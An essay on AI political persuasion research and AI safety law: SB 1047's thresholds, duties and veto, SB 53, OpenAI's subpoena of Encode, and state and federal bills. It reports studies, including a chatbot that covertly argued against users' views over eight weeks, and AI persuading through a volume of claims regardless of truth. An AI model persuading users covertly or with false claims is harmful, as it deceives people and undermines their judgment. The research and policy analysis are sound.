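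The fakes have continued. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examines 112 cases, of which 58 misrepresented prominent politicians, mostly through faked video or audio. But these cases can't show how many people believed the fakes. Disclosure rules are weakest against this kind of deception, because someone who clones a president's voice to mislead voters won't label it honestly.

A chatbot that argues openly is a different kind of threat, and the evidence that it can persuade people is much stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's views 4.6 points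 further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes.

The AI beat the debaters by writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect, whether or not the claims were true, and people were bad at noticing which were false. Limiting the length and speed of replies would therefore have weakened the AI much more than a label did in the message experiment, but it would also make chatbots worse at other tasks.

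Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

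| Experiment | What the AI did | What people knew | Change in views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued openly in one conversation | Not told whether their partner was human | 12.9 points at once, 1.9 points five to ten months later |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued covertly over eight weeks | They were using a chatbot, but not that it had an aim | 1 point |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued openly in one conversation | They were using a chatbot | 21 points |

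The 12.9 is a shift on a 0–100 scale of agreement and the 21 is the equivalent on a yes-or-no question, so the two are not directly comparable. The difference between 1 and 21 is more informative. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

Campaigns ran into this problem in the 2026 midterms. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign whose AI text messages got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. At that rate, 170 of every 10,000 voters would reply, and even if the chatbot had the full 21-point effect on all of them, it would win over about 36. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated ads and still did worse than their polls predicted. That is weaker evidence, because many other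 things affect an election and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads.

If a single company's chatbot reached half the electorate, and votes moved as easily as views on an economic policy, a one-point effect from covert persuasion would still shift the overall vote by half a point, enough to decide a very close race. Disclosing that the chatbot is an AI wouldn't prevent this, because the people in the covert group already knew they were talking to one. None of the four laws above would have required anyone to tell them that it was trying to change their minds.

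A more useful rule might require the operator to reveal that aim and who is paying for it, as American law already does for many political ads. Voters might still be persuaded, but they could at least decide whether to have the conversation. Teaching people about AI may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some success with this.

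## SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

SB 1047, Encode Justice's best-known bill, was about what a developer must do before anyone uses a model, whereas disclosure laws govern how a company's chatbot deals with its users. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, nine days before the podcast episode came out. None of the episode's chapter titles mentions the bill, so it may not have come up.

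Encode Justice cosponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action. Revanur, then 19, testified for it twice and had two minutes each time. On 2 April, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), she began with social media and said she had seen her peers "grow addicted to screens and be nudged to suicide". She then described two new OpenAI products, one that generates realistic video and one that copies a voice from a short clip, and said she feared the risks of severe harm were compounding as models improved.

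SB 1047 dealt only with disasters, so it would have done nothing about addictive feeds or cloned voices. Revanur's examples worked as an analogy: society waited too long to regulate one technology and shouldn't repeat the mistake with a more powerful one.

At her second appearance, on 18 June, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), she argued that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves when safety cuts into profits, and that the bill's opponents had "already made similar commitments voluntarily". If so, they could hardly call compliance impossible. A representative of the Future of Life Institute spoke in support at both hearings, so the podcast's publisher and its guest were backing the same bill within weeks of the episode.

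### Which models the bill covered

The final text of SB 1047 is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the dollar threshold would have risen only with inflation.

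Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, for 150 days, or about 1.3 × 10^7 seconds. The training takes 20,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 1.3 × 10^7, or about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just over the first threshold. The chips run for a total of 72 million hours. At $2 an hour, the training costs $144 million and the bill covers the model. At $1.25 an hour, it costs $90 million and the bill doesn't cover the same model. As computing got cheaper, the bill would have exempted increasingly powerful models.

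Suppose a second company fine-tunes the $144 million model by training it further. If the second company uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spends over $10 million, it becomes the developer of a new covered model and takes on all of a developer's duties. If it uses only 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $14 million, the first company must still take reasonable care that the altered version doesn't cause a critical harm.

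The bill defined critical harm as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

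The model had to cause the harm or materially enable it. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

### What developers would have had to do

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the plan, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and show the full version to the state attorney general on request.

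Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to test it and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released or used the model. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model.

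Developers could not punish or silence employees who gave the state evidence of danger, and they had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Only the attorney general could sue over the safety duties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. For the invented model, the maximum would be $14.4 million for a first violation and $43.2 million for a later one, plus any damages.

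### The arguments over the bill

Wiener told the June hearing that the large labs had all said they were doing such tests or intended to. He argued that a law was still necessary because nobody knew who would run the companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face. Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action added that when promises are purely voluntary, the companies that keep them fall behind less careful competitors.

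Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be liable when strangers misused their models, even if the strangers had broken through the safeguards to do it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) that the bill required only reasonable care, the ordinary standard in common law. A court would have considered how good a developer's safety plan was, whether staff followed it and how it compared with similar developers' plans. A company that had tested thoroughly would have had a decent defence. The objection had more force in April, when the bill still called for developers to make a "positive safety determination" about their models.

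Open models were a harder problem. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can run it, alter it and remove its safeguards. House Science Committee Democrats warned in a letter that the bill would push developers towards closed models and drive open research out of California. The sponsors answered in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still publish any model after testing it and reasonably judging it safe. The shutdown duty also applied only to copies under the developer's control. So the bill didn't ban open models, but it would still have burdened their developers more, because they would have had to plan for alterations they could neither see nor reverse. Whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous the models are. If a model could help someone make a virus, the fact that it can't be recalled is a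 good reason for more caution.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, thought the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models. This makes sense for bail scores, where the court decides how to use the tool and can be held responsible for it. It works badly for a biological attack, because the attacker will ignore any rule about use and only the developer can test the model before the attacker gets it.

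The association also argued that new companies would soon be able to reach 10^26 operations, though the $100 million threshold largely resolves that concern. In June, a small weather-forecasting company from San Diego conceded that the bill wouldn't cover its model, but feared losing access to a larger model it built on. Wiener, whose district has many AI startups, said complaints that the bill favoured big companies tended to come from the big companies themselves.

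### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

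The first complaint suggests covering more models, while the second suggests exempting large models that do harmless work. The first is right that cost is a crude measure of danger, but a law that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having. The second is mistaken about the risk, because a model used mostly to draft emails can still help with a weapon if someone asks it to.

Newsom agreed, however, that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that it might have to act alone if Congress didn't act. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and where they are heading, and announced that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers. Their working group reported the following year.

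### What survived in SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Encode cosponsored it with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its cost threshold. Most of its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

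| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Company must publish a plan and follow it, but largely sets its own standards |
| Dangerous models | No use or release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut the model down | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped; company must describe how it uses outside assessors |
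| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Use inside the company | Same tests and same ban as for release | Company must manage the risks and send the state summaries of its assessments |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
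| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

If the developer of the hypothetical model earned $200 million a year, SB 1047 would have imposed every duty in the table. SB 53 would require the company to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not require a safety plan.

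SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly. SB 1047 would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, theft counts only if it leads to death or injury, when a warning is much less useful. However, SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer merely for breaking its own published plan, whereas SB 1047's percentage penalties would have required actual harm or an imminent threat. This gives developers a reason to follow their plans, but also to promise less in them.

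Revanur told 80,000 Hours that she was especially proud of SB 53's coverage of internal use, which industry had tried to remove. This coverage matters because a company may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Revanur is right that no such reporting channel existed before, since SB 53 was the first of the two bills to become law. But SB 1047 would have gone further by forbidding companies to use an unreasonably dangerous model even internally.

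### Did the vetoed bill make SB 53 possible?

Revanur said the campaign for SB 1047 built a coalition, got legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier models and brought Encode close to Wiener's office. It also caught the attention of Newsom, who said the bill had created its own weather system. She suggested one could even argue that SB 53 needed SB 1047 to pass as it did. Qureshi raised the obvious alternative explanations, and Revanur called them fair.

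One is that SB 53 passed because it was weaker. The table supports this, and so does the history of the audit requirement. In July 2025 the bill still required audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Revanur says Encode had to negotiate them away. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that, by Encode's own account, the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. That involvement would have made the bill easier for him to sign.

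Another explanation is that SB 53 came from Newsom's experts, who recommended the transparency and whistleblower protections that became its core. But this helps Revanur's case more than it hurts it, because Newsom announced his work with the experts when he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener's office also says Newsom convened the group after the veto. Without the bill, Newsom would have had less reason to ask for a report.

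The strongest rival explanation for SB 53 is that conditions changed between the two votes. AI improved quickly, especially with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and companies' own reports described worrying new abilities. The large developers had also begun publishing safety plans voluntarily, so SB 53 required something most of them already did. SB 1047 did not cause the technical progress, which might have led to a modest transparency law on its own. New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2025, though no earlier version had been vetoed there.

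SB 1047 probably made SB 53 come sooner and gave it much of its shape, but it is much harder to believe that SB 53 depended on it. It is also unclear how much credit Encode deserves, since two other cosponsors, a determined senator and some of the world's best-known AI scientists also backed SB 1047.

### OpenAI's subpoena

While legislators were negotiating SB 53 in the summer of 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, during dinner and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. Earlier that year, Encode had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. In October, Calvin made the subpoena public in a thread that got six million views and said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators.

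OpenAI called this routine litigation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered a lawsuit on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk. That could justify questions about money and about Musk, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. The timing also made the request look like intimidation to many people, including some OpenAI employees.

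In a conciliatory public statement, Revanur called the concern about collusion reasonable and said OpenAI wanted to be a force for good. Qureshi suggested that Encode had been frightened into appeasing the company. Revanur answered that she had wanted to expose the incident without ruling out working together, since Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill with the kind of audits it had opposed in California. She saw this as some vindication, though she also attributed the change to dissent among OpenAI's staff and the failure of its earlier lobbying.

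### New York, Illinois and Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, as SB 1047 would have done. Revanur said California's work had made Encode's job easier in New York. SB 53 may well have helped secure Hochul's signature, but New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act three months before California's passed SB 53.

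Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) reports broad support in the legislature. Qureshi had worried that California's weak law would become the standard elsewhere, and Illinois is good evidence against that. Still, the usefulness of an audit depends on the rules it checks. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own plan can discover that staff skipped a test, but may not discover that the test was too easy.

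Congress could override all three laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said this did too little.

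A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Those terms are closer to SB 1047 than to anything the states have enacted. Revanur had predicted in May that state laws would force Congress to offer something stronger in exchange for preemption. The Senate draft fits her prediction, although growing alarm about AI could also explain its stronger terms. By early December 2026, neither draft had become law, and the state laws still stood.

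Encode's coalition has helped keep the state laws in force, and its breadth doesn't seem to have weakened SB 53. Labour unions and Hollywood actors had supported the tougher SB 1047, and the audits were removed under pressure from opponents and the governor's office. The greater danger may be that the allies split. The House draft would block state laws on developing models, so it might spare many of the rules that parents want for companion chatbots and performers want for voice cloning, while suspending the laws on catastrophic risk. Revanur said in May that the other side had not yet found an offer that would get any of her allies to "peel", but a bill like the House draft could be one.
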